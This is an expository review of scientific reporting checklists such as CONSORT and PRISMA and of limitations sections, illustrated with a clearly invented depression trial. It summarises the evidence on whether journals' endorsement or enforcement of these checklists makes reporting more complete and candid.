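# Limitations Sections and Reporting Checklists in Science, and What They Suggest for AI Research Assistants

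## What limitations sections and reporting checklists require, and how their effects are measured

Journals and conferences use limitations sections and reporting checklists to get authors to disclose the weaknesses and methods of their research. Readers mostly have to take authors' word for how many patients dropped out, which analyses failed, and what the team would do differently. A candor mandate is a rule that authors must disclose such things in a set form. Medicine has had such rules since the 1990s, and several other fields have followed. Whether these rules work is now also a question for AI systems that carry out research or write it up for people, but most of the evidence comes from human authors.

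A limitations section is a labeled part of a paper in which authors state what weakens or bounds their findings. In medicine, the expectation that authors state limitations goes back at least to 1991, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors suggested that they do so in the discussion section (*Frequency of limitations statements in original research articles*).

A reporting guideline is an agreed list of what a paper of a given type must report. According to the EQUATOR Network's *What is a reporting guideline?*, the guideline's developers must also use an explicit method and explain how they arrived at the list. The network keeps a public collection of more than 600 guidelines for health research. One of the oldest is CONSORT, for randomized trials, first published in 1996. Most guidelines come with a checklist, a form on which authors state whether and where the paper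 reports each item. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, also has a checklist.

Limitations sections and reporting checklists overlap, because many reporting guidelines include an item on limitations. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, a survey of how biomedical authors acknowledge limitations, quotes two of these items. Under CONSORT, authors should address sources of potential bias and imprecision. STROBE, the guideline for observational studies, requires more: "Discuss both direction and magnitude of any potential bias." Neither item makes a study better, and a badly designed trial can satisfy every line of a reporting guideline if its authors describe the design fully.

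### Why disclosure needs a rule

*Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies* (Puhan, Akl and colleagues, 2012) argues that researchers usually know their own study's flaws better than anyone else but have the most to lose by naming them. They saw firsthand where the study went wrong, and they often know the subject well enough to judge which way an error pushed the result. Many also suspect that past a certain level of openness, their paper's chance of acceptance falls, perhaps to zero.

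Puhan and colleagues think that disclosing limitations can also help authors, because a reader who spots an unmentioned flaw may conclude that the authors never noticed it. They also think editors should count a missing discussion of limitations against a manuscript. Their paper is a commentary by people with long experience as authors and editors. It did not test whether authors are right to fear that disclosure will hurt them, or whether the proposed editorial policy would help.

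Harwood, Albury and colleagues (2026), in *What influences whether researchers adhere to healthcare reporting guidelines successfully?*, found some direct evidence of this fear when they pooled 18 studies that had collected researchers' comments on reporting guidelines. Some researchers worried that an incomplete checklist would make their study look less than perfect. Others objected to items worded as though every team had taken a certain step, which may "force people to lie/mislead". The comments don't show how common the fear is, because the studies asked different questions and Harwood and colleagues did not rank their themes by frequency.

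A rule requiring every paper to disclose its limitations can help, because a paper that does so no longer stands out. But authors who still fear disclosing too much can meet the requirement with boilerplate, text that could go into another paper unchanged. Puhan and colleagues recognized this possibility and noted that nobody knew whether authors were disclosing the limitations most likely to matter.

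### Endorsement and enforcement

The effect of a reporting guideline depends largely on whether anyone checks that papers follow it. A journal endorses a guideline when it recommends or requires it without checking. It enforces the guideline when an editor, a reviewer or software checks the items and the journal returns or rejects papers that fall short.

Papers differ slightly on where endorsement of a reporting guideline ends and implementation begins. Blanco, Altman and colleagues (2019), in *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines*, count an editorial supporting a guideline, a mention in the instructions to authors, and a requirement to submit a completed checklist with page numbers as endorsement. They reserve "implementation" for steps that ensure authors comply. McGrath, Moher and McInnes (2019), in *Steps toward more complete reporting of systematic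 reviews of diagnostic test accuracy*, classify the compulsory checklist as implementation. The stricter definition from Blanco and colleagues seems right to the extent that authors can fill in a checklist wrongly without consequence when nobody reads it.

Journals that endorse a checklist do not always require authors to use it. Shamseer, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, read the instructions to authors of 168 medical journals. Of the 106 that mentioned CONSORT, 44 required authors to use it, 56 recommended it, and six used wording too vague to classify. It is not known how many journals then check the papers, and Shamseer and colleagues consider this difficult to find out. McGrath and colleagues say that checking every manuscript by hand would be an enormous burden for a journal, so the work falls largely to peer reviewers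 and individual editors.

One researcher in the synthesis by Harwood and colleagues had never heard of an editor or reviewer challenging a claim to have met every STROBE item, and called the compulsory checklist "administrative busywork". A few others said they were more likely to comply if they expected the journal to insist.

### Five levels of disclosure

A mandate can succeed in a weak sense and fail in a stronger one, so a claim that it "works" needs a level attached.

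| Level | Meaning | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The required section or answer exists | The paper, or software that searches it |
| Completeness | The share of required items that the paper reports | The paper and the list of items |
| Specificity | How far a disclosure names a flaw of this study rather than one that fits any study | A reader who understands the study |
| Accuracy | Whether the disclosure is true and includes the flaws that matter most | The study's records, data or code |
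| Consequence | Whether a disclosed flaw changes the authors' conclusions or the readers' beliefs | A comparison of flaws with conclusions, or an experiment on readers |

Success at one level does not ensure success at the next, because each level requires something different from authors. They can add a heading in a minute, but giving up a claim may keep the paper from being published. Levels further down the table also take more work to check, which gives journals and researchers a reason to check only those near the top.

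A paper can also meet a higher level without meeting the lower ones. Careful authors can temper their conclusions without writing a labeled limitations section, and *Frequency of limitations statements in original research articles* notes that authors discuss limitations in so many ways that it is hard to check even whether a paper discusses them.

### An invented trial that lost 30% of its patients

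Suppose a team tests whether a drug prevents relapse in depression. It randomly assigns 500 patients to the drug and 500 to a placebo. Six months later, it has lost contact with 180 patients on the drug and 120 on the placebo. Among the rest, 64 of 320 on the drug (20%) and 114 of 380 on the placebo (30%) have relapsed. The team concludes that the drug prevents relapse. Under the heading "Limitations", it writes, "Our sample may not generalize to other populations."

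The paper passes the test for presence and may also score well on completeness. Suppose the checklist has 20 items and the paper reports 19, including the number of patients lost from each group, which appears in a diagram. The paper scores 95%, even though it never explains how the 300 missing patients affect the result. If it had omitted the number of losses instead, it would still score 95% when all items are weighted equally, as is common. The paper fails on specificity because its one sentence on limitations would fit almost any trial.

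A different statement might read, "36% of patients on the drug and 24% on the placebo dropped out. Most of those who left the drug group had reported worsening mood at their last visit, so our figures probably overstate the benefit. If they relapsed at twice the rate of the drug patients we followed, the benefit shrinks from ten percentage points to about three, a difference that chance could explain. The trial does not establish that the drug prevents relapse."

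This gives the flaw, the likely direction and possible size of the bias, and its effect on the conclusion, which is close to the standard that Puhan and colleagues set. They want authors to report every limitation that may have affected the quality of the evidence, judge the direction and magnitude of the bias, and explain their reasoning so that readers can disagree. They also want authors to say where the findings stop applying in practice (which is where a remark about generalizing belongs), which strengths offset the flaws, and how a later study could avoid those flaws.

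Judging which way lost patients bias a trial's results requires knowledge of that trial. Patients lost to follow-up often fare worse than those who stay, according to earlier research cited in *LOST to follow-up Information in Trials (LOST-IT)* (Akl, Briel and colleagues, 2009). But some stay away because they feel well, as *Evidence-based medicine* points out. Akl and colleagues also note that no study up to then had found a statistically significant link between the extent of the losses and the size of the reported effects. One explanation they offer is that the bias runs in different directions in different trials. A general rule therefore cannot replace the authors' own account of why patients left.

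A standard way to assess the size of the bias is to recalculate the result under various assumptions about the missing patients. Akl and colleagues planned to apply the first, second and last assumptions in this table, among others, to published trials. The third is a milder assumption related to others on their list.

| Assumption about the lost patients | Relapse on drug | Relapse on placebo | Difference |
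|---|---|---|---|
| None relapsed | 12.8% | 22.8% | Drug better by 10 points |
| All relapsed | 48.8% | 46.8% | Drug worse by 2 points |
| On the drug, twice the rate of followed patients; on placebo, the same rate | 27.2% | 30.0% | Drug better by 2.8 points |
| Worst case: all relapsed on the drug, none on placebo | 48.8% | 22.8% | Drug worse by 26 points |

The worst case is deliberately extreme, and few people would think it likely. The third row is more troubling because it requires only a moderate difference between the patients who left the drug group and those who stayed. If the lost placebo patients relapsed at the same rate as those the team followed, the benefit would disappear once 86 of the 180 lost drug patients relapsed. *Evidence-based medicine* warns that fixed cutoffs, such as treating a loss below 20% as safe, are often misleading because the amount of loss a trial can tolerate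 depends on its results.

A statement can have all this detail and still be inaccurate. It might report exactly how many patients dropped out and add that they left for reasons unrelated to treatment, when the clinic's notes record worsening mood for most of them. Readers couldn't detect that from the paper. A statement might also describe a faulty questionnaire at one hospital precisely and truthfully but leave out the dropouts. It would still be inaccurate as a disclosure, because it omits the most important flaw.

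Even a good limitations statement may not change what a paper claims. It could appear on the ninth page while the abstract still states that the drug prevents relapse. To address this, Puhan and colleagues propose that the abstract include one sentence on the one or two main limitations, and that the conclusion reflect how serious they are. Only a study of readers can show whether they then lower their confidence in the finding.

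### How researchers measure the effect of a mandate

Most evaluations measure how complete the reporting is. Blanco and colleagues found tests of 11 kinds of intervention, and the usual outcomes were a score for each paper, the percentage of items reported, or the percentage of papers that complied with a given item. These measures describe a paper's text without comparing it to what happened in the study, so even a faultless evaluation of this type does not show whether the paper is accurate.

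The simplest design is the before-and-after comparison, in which researchers score papers from before and after a rule took effect. Portela, Pronovost and colleagues (2015) explain in *How to study improvement interventions* that this design is vulnerable to background trends. If reporting was already improving, the later papers will look better even if the rule had no effect.

An interrupted time series deals with this by using many measurements on both sides of the change. Researchers fit the earlier trend, project it forward as an estimate of what would have happened without the rule, and compare the later measurements with the projection. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the basic model:

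Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

Y is the outcome, such as the average completeness of a month's papers, and T is the time since the start of the series. X is 0 before the rule and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the rule, β₂ is any sudden jump when the rule takes effect, and β₃ is any change in slope. Their worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places in January 2005, after which hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell about 11% below the projection. The design misleads when something else happens at about the same time, such as the arrival of a new editor or a revised guideline at a journal. Analysts can also fool themselves by choosing between a jump and a change in slope after seeing the data.

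Another common approach is to compare journals that endorse a guideline with journals that do not. Journals that endorse a guideline may also have more staff, stricter reviewers and more practiced authors, which would inflate the apparent effect. The comparison may also understate the effect, because authors use guidelines without being told to. McGrath and colleagues describe a sample of 100 systematic reviews (papers that gather and assess all the studies on a question) of diagnostic tests. Two thirds cited PRISMA, the guideline for such reviews, or one of its extensions, but only one third had gone to journals that endorsed a guideline of this kind. With so many users in the comparison group, a real benefit of using the guideline could go undetected.

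A randomized trial assigns manuscripts or journals to the rule by chance, which on average evens out even unmeasured differences between the groups. The main threat is contamination, which shrinks the measured effect when editors and authors in the control group learn of the rule and start to follow it. Researchers can reduce contamination by randomizing whole journals instead of single manuscripts, but they then need a larger sample, as Portela and colleagues note of such designs in general. Trials are rare in this field. Of the 90 evaluations that Blanco and colleagues collected, four were randomized and the other 86 were observational, which left them open to the distortions of weaker designs.

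## CONSORT and the reporting of randomized trials

Researchers have evaluated CONSORT with every design described above, from before-and-after comparisons to randomized experiments on journals' own manuscripts. Nearly all of these studies measured how completely authors reported their trials, so they show fairly well how far a checklist can get authors to describe their methods, but much less about whether authors have become more open about their trials' weaknesses.

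### What authors must report

Two groups worked on standards for trial reports in 1994, which led to the first CONSORT statement in 1996. Its developers revised it in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The checklist had 22 items in 2001 and now has 30, and authors also fill in a diagram showing how many participants reached each stage of the trial. For *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) collected published criticisms, surveyed people about possible changes (317 responded in the first round), and discussed the results with 30 experts over two days. They added seven items, including ones on data sharing, authors' conflicts of interest and the handling of missing data.

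Several items concern how patients were assigned to groups. Authors must explain how they produced the random order of assignments. The word "random" is not enough, because some researchers have used it for assigning patients alternately or by date of birth. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the long companion to the checklist, that trials using such methods generally give biased results.

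A random order does not prevent bias if the person enrolling patients knows the next assignment. A doctor who wants the new drug to do well could delay enrolling a severely ill patient until the next place is in the placebo group. Allocation concealment prevents this by hiding each assignment until the patient has enrolled. Some trials use a central telephone service, and many use sealed envelopes. One team quoted in the companion document lined its envelopes with aluminum foil so that nobody could read them against a bright light, and videotaped them while they were still sealed. Blinding, which hides the treatment after assignment, is not always possible, but concealment is. Trials with inadequate or unclear concealment tend to report larger treatment effects, so a reader who cannot find this detail has some reason to distrust the result.

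The participant diagram and its related items require authors to report how many people were lost from each group and why. In the invented depression trial, the team would have to report the 180 and 120 missing patients and, if it followed the item fully, that worsening mood was a common reason for leaving. One of the new items would also require the team to explain how its analysis dealt with the missing patients. CONSORT's items on methods and results would therefore reveal much of the trial's main flaw before the discussion of limitations.

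The last item on the list is limitations, which covers potential bias, imprecision, generalizability and, where relevant, multiplicity, which means running so many analyses that some succeed by chance. Generalizability had its own item until 2025. Merging the two may have a small drawback, since a remark such as "Our sample may not generalize to other populations" now satisfies part of the limitations item. Unlike STROBE, CONSORT still does not require authors to give the direction or size of a bias.

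The companion document's two examples of good reporting differ considerably in this respect. One, from a trial of knee surgery, says that some patients assigned to surgery never had it, so the true benefit could be somewhat greater than the main analysis suggests. That identifies a flaw in this trial and the direction of the error. The other, from a trial of heart patients, lists as a limitation that 85% of the patients were men, but the quoted passage doesn't say how the result might differ in women.

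### Journals that endorse CONSORT

The largest review of CONSORT's effects comes from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. *Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. It defined endorsement of CONSORT broadly, to include anything from a supportive editorial to a compulsory checklist.

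The review had 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details about blinding, and a total score. For each outcome, Turner and colleagues compared endorsing journals with other journals, endorsing journals before and after they endorsed, and trials published before and after CONSORT appeared. These three comparisons produced 81 pooled results, and 69 of them favored CONSORT, according to the abridged version of the review, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (2012).

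This tally is weaker evidence than it looks. If CONSORT had no effect, about half the results would still favor it by chance, and the results are not independent, because many of them draw on the same evaluations. According to the figures in the full review, only 18 of the 81 favored CONSORT at the strict 1% significance level that Turner and colleagues chose. Many of the others were based on a few small evaluations.

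Turner and colleagues consider the comparison between endorsing and non-endorsing journals the most reliable of the three. In that comparison, 25 of the 27 outcomes favored endorsing journals, and five were statistically significant: the total score and the first four items in this table.

| What authors had to report | Trials | Relative risk (99% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 2,396 | 1.81 (1.25 to 2.61) |
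| How they chose the sample size | 1,843 | 1.61 (1.13 to 2.29) |
| How they generated the random sequence | 2,231 | 1.59 (1.38 to 1.84) |
| Scientific background | 513 | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) |
| Details of the treatments | 638 | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.05) |
| Who could take part | 683 | 0.95 (0.56 to 1.62) |

The relative risk is the share of trials in endorsing journals that reported an item adequately, divided by the same share in other journals. In endorsing journals, 393 of 876 trials (45%) reported allocation concealment adequately, compared with 329 of 1,520 (22%) in other journals, a ratio of about 2.1. The pooled relative risk is lower, at 1.81, because a meta-analysis calculates the ratio within each evaluation first and then averages the ratios.

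About 22 of every 100 trials in journals that do not endorse CONSORT describe allocation concealment adequately. A relative risk of 1.81 means that about 39 of every 100 would do so in endorsing journals, with a confidence interval of 27 to 56. This is an 81% increase, but about 61 of every 100 trials in endorsing journals would still lack an adequate description, even though those journals had told authors to follow CONSORT.

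The effect on the reporting of scientific background is small because almost all authors explain why they ran their trial even without a checklist.

It is hard to know how much of the difference endorsement caused. None of the 50 evaluations was a randomized trial, and only four of the 53 publications describing them adjusted for other differences between the groups. One evaluation of obstetric trials found that the only predictor of better reporting was whether a trial had several centers. Large trials of this kind may have more statistical help, and if they also tend to be published in journals that endorse CONSORT, the difference will partly reflect what the trial teams would have done anyway.

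Comparing the same journals before and after endorsement removes some of this problem. The share of trials that fully reported how many participants they analyzed rose from 38% before endorsement to 76% after. But reporting was improving in general, and few evaluations made this comparison. One evaluation, of 75 trials, found the opposite for the blinding of treatments, which papers described only about a quarter as often after endorsement as before, though with so few trials this may be a fluke.

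Turner and colleagues believe that they underestimated CONSORT's effect, because some authors ignore a journal's endorsement and others use the checklist unprompted. But endorsing journals may also have better authors and staff, which would make the effect look larger, and the data do not show which bias is greater. (Three of the abridged version's five authors lead the CONSORT group, which they disclose.) The CONSORT 2025 statement cites the review as evidence of an association but acknowledges that "a causal effect cannot be proven." The evidence is even weaker for reporting guidelines in general. According to *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* (2024), Stevens and colleagues reviewed nine guidelines and reached no firm conclusion on whether endorsement is associated with more complete reports.

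The review also offers little evidence on candor about weaknesses, because the 2001 checklist had no separate item on limitations. The closest items were interpretation and generalizability. Reporting of interpretation did not improve after CONSORT's publication, with a relative risk of 0.99 across 7,989 trials. Reporting of generalizability improved after journals endorsed CONSORT, but that result comes from a single evaluation of 442 trials. The clearest gains were in facts about method, such as how the team chose its sample size, which are easy to report if the team did the work properly.

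### Journals that enforce it

Turner and colleagues could not find out which endorsing journals checked manuscripts. Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues (2012) studied only five journals and found out by asking the editors. *Effect of editors’ implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts* examined CONSORT for Abstracts, a short extension published in January 2008. Abstracts matter because many readers read only the abstract of a trial report.

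The five were leading general medical journals. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* did not mention the extension in their instructions to authors. The *BMJ* mentioned it but had no policy for implementing it. *Annals of Internal Medicine* and the *Lancet* mentioned it and had a process for applying it. Editors emailed authors at the revision stage and asked them to make the abstract follow the extension, or assistant editors changed the abstract themselves near the end of the process.

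Hopewell and colleagues scored 955 abstracts from 2006 to 2009 on nine items that fewer than half of the 2006 abstracts had included, among them allocation concealment, harms and the source of funding. Any effect of the guideline would be easiest to detect in these neglected items. They fitted an interrupted time series, excluding the three months after the guideline's publication as a transition period.

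At the two enforcing journals, the average abstract contained 1.52 of the nine items in January 2006 and 2.56 just before the extension appeared. The average then jumped by 1.50 items (β₂ in the model given earlier), while the change in slope (β₃) was too small to distinguish from zero. By December 2009 the average was 5.41 items, compared with about 3.5 if the earlier trend had continued. For the five most neglected items, the average rose from 0.42 before the extension to 2.91 at the end of the study.

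The other three journals showed no significant change in level or trend. A general improvement in abstracts, or growing awareness of CONSORT among authors, should have raised scores at all five. Hopewell and colleagues also compared the two groups directly and found that the jump at the enforcing journals was larger by 1.90 items.

Only two of the study's five journals enforced the guideline, and only one endorsed it without enforcing it. All five have large staffs, and smaller journals may not be able to do the same checks. The two people who scored the abstracts also knew which journal each came from. Editors also made some of the improvements themselves. An assistant editor who adds the funding source to an abstract helps readers but doesn't make the author more forthcoming.

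### Trials of ways to raise compliance

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested a more thorough check at *BMJ Open*, which requires a completed CONSORT checklist with trial submissions. They randomly assigned 12 manuscripts to the usual peer review and 12 to the same review plus a check by a doctoral student who had spent two years studying how to improve adherence to reporting guidelines.

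The student looked for eight core items, using the authors' own checklist to find where each one was supposed to be. He then wrote the authors a list of specific requests, each with an example of good wording. One request was to state exactly who was blinded, not just that the trial was "double-blind". The editor sent this list with the reviewers' reports. Two senior researchers scored the revised manuscripts without knowing which ones had received the check.

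Manuscripts with the extra check had an average final score of 7.01 out of eight items, compared with 5.68 for the others. After adjusting for starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). The trial was small, and the journal rejected six of the 24 manuscripts after review. These had no revised version to score, so Blanco and colleagues gave each one a final score of eight minus its starting score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported trial is an editorial success. A rejected manuscript that reported two items was therefore scored as if it reported six. This rule is odd, although it applied to three manuscripts in each group.

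The starting scores are at least as informative as the result. All 24 manuscripts had been submitted with a completed checklist, yet on average they adequately reported fewer than five of the eight items. The checklists were often wrong, or at least generous, about what the manuscripts reported. The journal's editors were not checking them closely either. Before the trial, Blanco and colleagues noticed that editors occasionally sent trial reports out for review without a checklist, although the journal required one.

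The check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript for those eight items alone, so journals would understandably prefer to ask their peer reviewers to do it. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, had already tried that at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish journal of internal medicine. They divided manuscripts among four arrangements: ordinary clinical reviewers, clinical reviewers with a suggestion that they use a checklist such as CONSORT, clinical reviewers plus a statistician, or all of these together. Adding the statistician improved the papers but suggesting the checklist did not, according to *Common misconceptions held by health researchers when interpreting linear regression assumptions*.

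*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* gives some further support for adding a statistical reviewer. It combines this trial with another by the same team at the same journal, for a total of 105 manuscripts. The final manuscripts were better with a statistical reviewer, by a little over half a standard deviation in quality.

Cobo and colleagues ran a second trial, published in 2011, that added a review applying the reporting guidelines. Turner and colleagues report that this time the revised manuscripts were better. The results probably differed because clinical reviewers in the 2007 trial could ignore the suggestion to use the guidelines, whereas the 2011 trial made a review with the guidelines part of the process.

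This fits the results at *BMJ Open* and for the abstracts in the *Lancet* and *Annals*. In each successful case, a particular person was assigned to look for missing items, and the authors learned what was missing while they still needed the journal's approval. In the failed attempt, the checking fell to someone who also had other duties. Expertise may matter too, since the checker at *BMJ Open* knew CONSORT unusually well. None of these trials separated the effect of expertise from the effect of having a clear task.

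Some evidence suggests that the checker need not be an expert. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, early-career researchers received training and an online tool based on CONSORT, then assessed about 120 published trials. They detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process had. The study tested only detection, so it did not show whether papers would improve if journals used such reviewers.

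A less demanding option is to give ordinary reviewers a shorter list. *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers* (Speich, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) sets out the plan for a randomized trial of this idea. The 2007 result at *Medicina Clínica* is a reason to doubt that it will work, because a short list is easier to use but just as easy to ignore. Many journals' instructions to reviewers did not even mention reporting guidelines. Of the 41 sets examined in *Are Peer Reviewers Encouraged to Use Reporting Guidelines?*, 46% did.

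Authors can also get help earlier, while they are still writing. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues tested an online writing aid called COBWEB in a randomized trial published in 2015, and CONSORT 2025 has an expanded checklist on a similar model, with bullet points that break each item into its parts. This might reduce one kind of error, in which authors tick an item they have only partly reported. A single item on outcomes, for example, covers what the team measured, how it combined the measurements and when it took them, and an author who has reported only one of the three may tick the whole item in good faith.

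### How completely authors report trials now

Reporting has improved since the 1990s, but several of the most important items are still missing from most papers. The largest recent assessment, *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025), used the language model GPT-4o-mini to check whether 21,041 open-access trial reports published between 1966 and 2024 met each item of the 2010 version of CONSORT. The average paper from before 1990 met 27% of the items, compared with 57% for papers from 2010 onward.

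Reporting varied widely between items. About 96% of papers gave the scientific background and 89% stated the trial's objectives, but only 16% described how the team concealed the allocation. Reporting also varied by field, from 35% of items in pharmacology to 63% in urology and nephrology.

These percentages depend on how accurately the model assessed the papers. When people checked its assessments of 70 of the papers, they found 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong. Errors at that rate hardly affect the broad trend, but they matter a lot for rare items, such as the 1.6% of papers that the model classified as discussing whether the results apply elsewhere. The sample also excludes papers behind paywalls, and the model did not have access to methods published separately.

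Other large studies also found that reporting improved, but their rates differ. The 2025 companion document cites an evaluation of more than 176,000 trials in which the share that reported allocation concealment rose from 5% in 1966–90 to 19% in 2010–18. It also cites a study in which 57% of trials had used an adequate method of concealment, and others in which the figure was closer to 13%. The samples and standards vary too much to treat any one of these figures as the true rate.

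CONSORT's contribution to the long improvement in trial reporting is uncertain. Rademaker, Ramakers and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of the CONSORT statement*, examined 989 trials from recent Cochrane reviews, in which reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias as low, high or "unclear". An unclear rating usually means that the paper left out information the reviewer needed. Trials from 2010 onward had about 30% lower odds of an unclear rating than trials from 1995 or earlier. Trials from 1996 to 2009 showed no significant improvement overall, although the description of random sequences improved from 2001. If CONSORT was responsible, it took well over a decade to have a visible effect on these ratings. Across the whole sample, 61% of the ratings for allocation concealment were unclear.

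Abstracts also remain incomplete. In surgery, 356 trial abstracts reported an average of 6.1 of 15 items before CONSORT and 8.1 after it, according to figures quoted in *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* (2026).

Srinivasan and colleagues dropped four items from their analysis because the model could not judge them reliably: changes to the methods after the trial began, changes to its outcomes, interim analyses, and the reasons for stopping. Many trials have nothing to report on these items, and the model tended to treat the missing information as an omission. Human readers have the same difficulty. If a paper mentions no change of outcome, they cannot tell from the paper alone whether there was none or the authors chose not to report it.

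### Comparing the paper with the plan

A record made before the results were known can show whether a paper's primary outcome was the one originally planned. Trialists describe their planned outcomes in a protocol and in a public registry. Suppose a team running a depression trial registered relapse at six months as its main outcome, found little difference between groups, and then published mood scores at three months as the main outcome instead. CONSORT requires authors to report such a change and give the reason. If the team doesn't mention the change, its paper can still define its "primary outcome" fully and be rated complete on that item.

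Researchers call this outcome switching. The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre and colleagues, looked for it by comparing the outcomes reported in CONSORT-endorsing journals with those the trials had registered. The developers of CONSORT cite the project in arguing for public protocols. Their companion document describes wider evidence of important discrepancies between planned and published outcomes, often in favor of statistically significant results. A journal will not catch these discrepancies if it collects a completed checklist but never opens the registry entry.

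The reporting of harms shows the same gap between a paper and the underlying record. When researchers reanalyzed individual patient data from six trials of the drug gabapentin, they found important harms that the published reports had not disclosed. Another study compared journal articles with the data that the same trials had submitted to the US National Cancer Institute. The articles underreported milder side effects and reported severe ones inconsistently. Both examples come from the companion document, and in both, researchers needed the trial data to find the omissions.

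A missing detail can also make a trial look worse than it was. Researchers who read trial protocols found that some trials had concealed allocation properly even though their papers never mentioned it. A low completeness score is therefore weak evidence that a trial was badly run.

The 2025 revision makes trial reports easier for outsiders to check. A new section on open science brings together the registration number, the location of the protocol and statistical analysis plan, and the arrangements for sharing data and code. Authors must also report any outcomes or analyses they had not specified in advance. This disclosure depends on their honesty, but readers can check it against the registration and protocol if authors make them available. In the sample that Srinivasan and colleagues assessed, 2.2% of papers gave the location of the protocol, though about half the sample appeared before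 2010, and the 2001 checklist had no such item.

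## PRISMA and the reporting of systematic reviews

Systematic reviews find and assess studies by explicit methods, and many pool the results statistically in a meta-analysis. Doctors and policy makers often read a review instead of the studies, so they depend on the reviewers' account of where they searched, what they left out and why. That account used to be poor. *Evaluations of the uptake and impact of the Preferred Reporting Items* (Page and Moher, 2017) mentions a survey of 50 medical review articles from 1985 and 1986, only one of which clearly specified how its authors had found, selected and appraised the evidence.

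PRISMA appeared in 2009 as a checklist of 27 items. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) sets out the current version, which still has 27 numbered items, though some have several parts, making 42 in all. Authors must give the full search strategy for every database and say how many people screened each record. They must also name the studies that seemed to qualify but were excluded, and explain why. A flow diagram shows what happened to the records between the first search and the final set of studies. New items in 2020 cover competing interests, the availability of data, and how certain the reviewers are of the evidence for each outcome. Authors must also describe any departure from their registered plan.

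### Limitations of the evidence and of the review

PRISMA 2020 has one item for limitations of the evidence and another for limitations of the review process. Suppose a team reviews ten trials of the depression drug described earlier. The team would report under the first item that several trials lost contact with a third of their patients, and under the second that only one team member chose which trials to include.

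Most requirements to disclose limitations have a single item for them, which reviewers could satisfy by criticizing other people's studies. That does them little harm and may even make them look rigorous. PRISMA's item on the review process requires them to criticize their own work. But PRISMA's separate checklist for abstracts includes only the limitations of the evidence, so reviewers can leave the less comfortable disclosure, about their own process, in the body of the paper.

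Authors discuss limitations of the review process less often than limitations of the evidence. Suda, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reporting Quality Using the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Review*, scored 131 reviews from emergency medicine journals. Only one omitted limitations of the evidence, but 24 (18%) omitted limitations of the review process. *The adverse events of CDK4/6 inhibitors for HR+/ HER2- breast cancer* (2024), an overview of 24 reviews, lists the item on process limitations among those the reviews commonly omitted.

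Even when authors address the review process, they may end up writing about the evidence. *Oral Probiotics in Acne vulgaris* (2025) has a section on limitations of the review process, with PRISMA's item number in the heading. It gives four limitations. Two arise because only three trials qualified, which weakened the tests for small-study bias and prevented the reviewers from comparing subgroups. Another, that unpublished negative trials might exist, would apply to nearly any review. Only one concerns something the reviewers did, converting one trial's medians to means. A single example can't show how common this pattern is, but most evaluations would give a paper like this full marks for the item.

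### Changes in reporting since 2009

Page and Moher gathered 100 studies of PRISMA and its extensions, 57 of which had checked a total of 6,487 reviews against the 2009 checklist. Among the 2,382 reviews known to have appeared after 2009, more than 80% met each of 12 items, most of which are easy to report, such as the rationale and the characteristics of the included studies. Fewer than two thirds met each of nine other items, including the full search strategy, the risk of bias in the included studies, and funding. Only 21% met the item on whether the review had a protocol or registration number.

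Page and Moher suggest that items with several components are reported less well because authors address some parts and forget others. Some journals also make compliance difficult, for example by not allowing supplementary files, where a long search strategy would fit.

The newer reviews scored higher on nearly every item than the whole set did. This is weak evidence for PRISMA, because reporting could have improved without it. Page and Moher could not make a reliable before-and-after comparison either, since 43 of the 57 studies mixed reviews from before and after 2009, and most of those did not report how many came from each period. All 100 studies were observational, and Page and Moher found no prospective controlled study of whether PRISMA works. They contrast this with the evidence required before a new drug can be sold. The criticism comes partly from within PRISMA, since Moher was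 first author on the 2009 statement.

A later paper, *Changing patterns in reporting and sharing of review data in systematic reviews* (Nguyen, Kanukula and colleagues, 2022), drew a random sample of 300 reviews from late 2020, just before the revised PRISMA came out. It compared the 294 that dealt with health against 110 similar reviews from 2014, using the same criteria for both.

| What the review reported | 2014 | 2020 |
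|---|---|---|
| Use of a reporting guideline | 29% | 82% |
| Full search strategy for at least one database | 55% | 72% |
| Total number of records found | 83% | 100% |
| How the authors prepared data for the meta-analysis | 15% | 34% |

Citing a guideline became far more common, but the only reporting items that clearly improved are those in the other three rows. Five other items were above 90% in both years. Another six stayed below 80%, and their changes were too uncertain to interpret. In the full 2020 sample, 38% of reviews gave a registration record and 72% gave the source of funding.

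Nguyen and colleagues found no evidence that reviews citing a reporting guideline were more complete than other reviews on any of the 27 items they compared. We would expect a difference if citing a guideline led authors to follow it. However, only 55 reviews cited no guideline, and seven items were reported by more than 90% of reviews in both groups, so they could have missed a moderate benefit.

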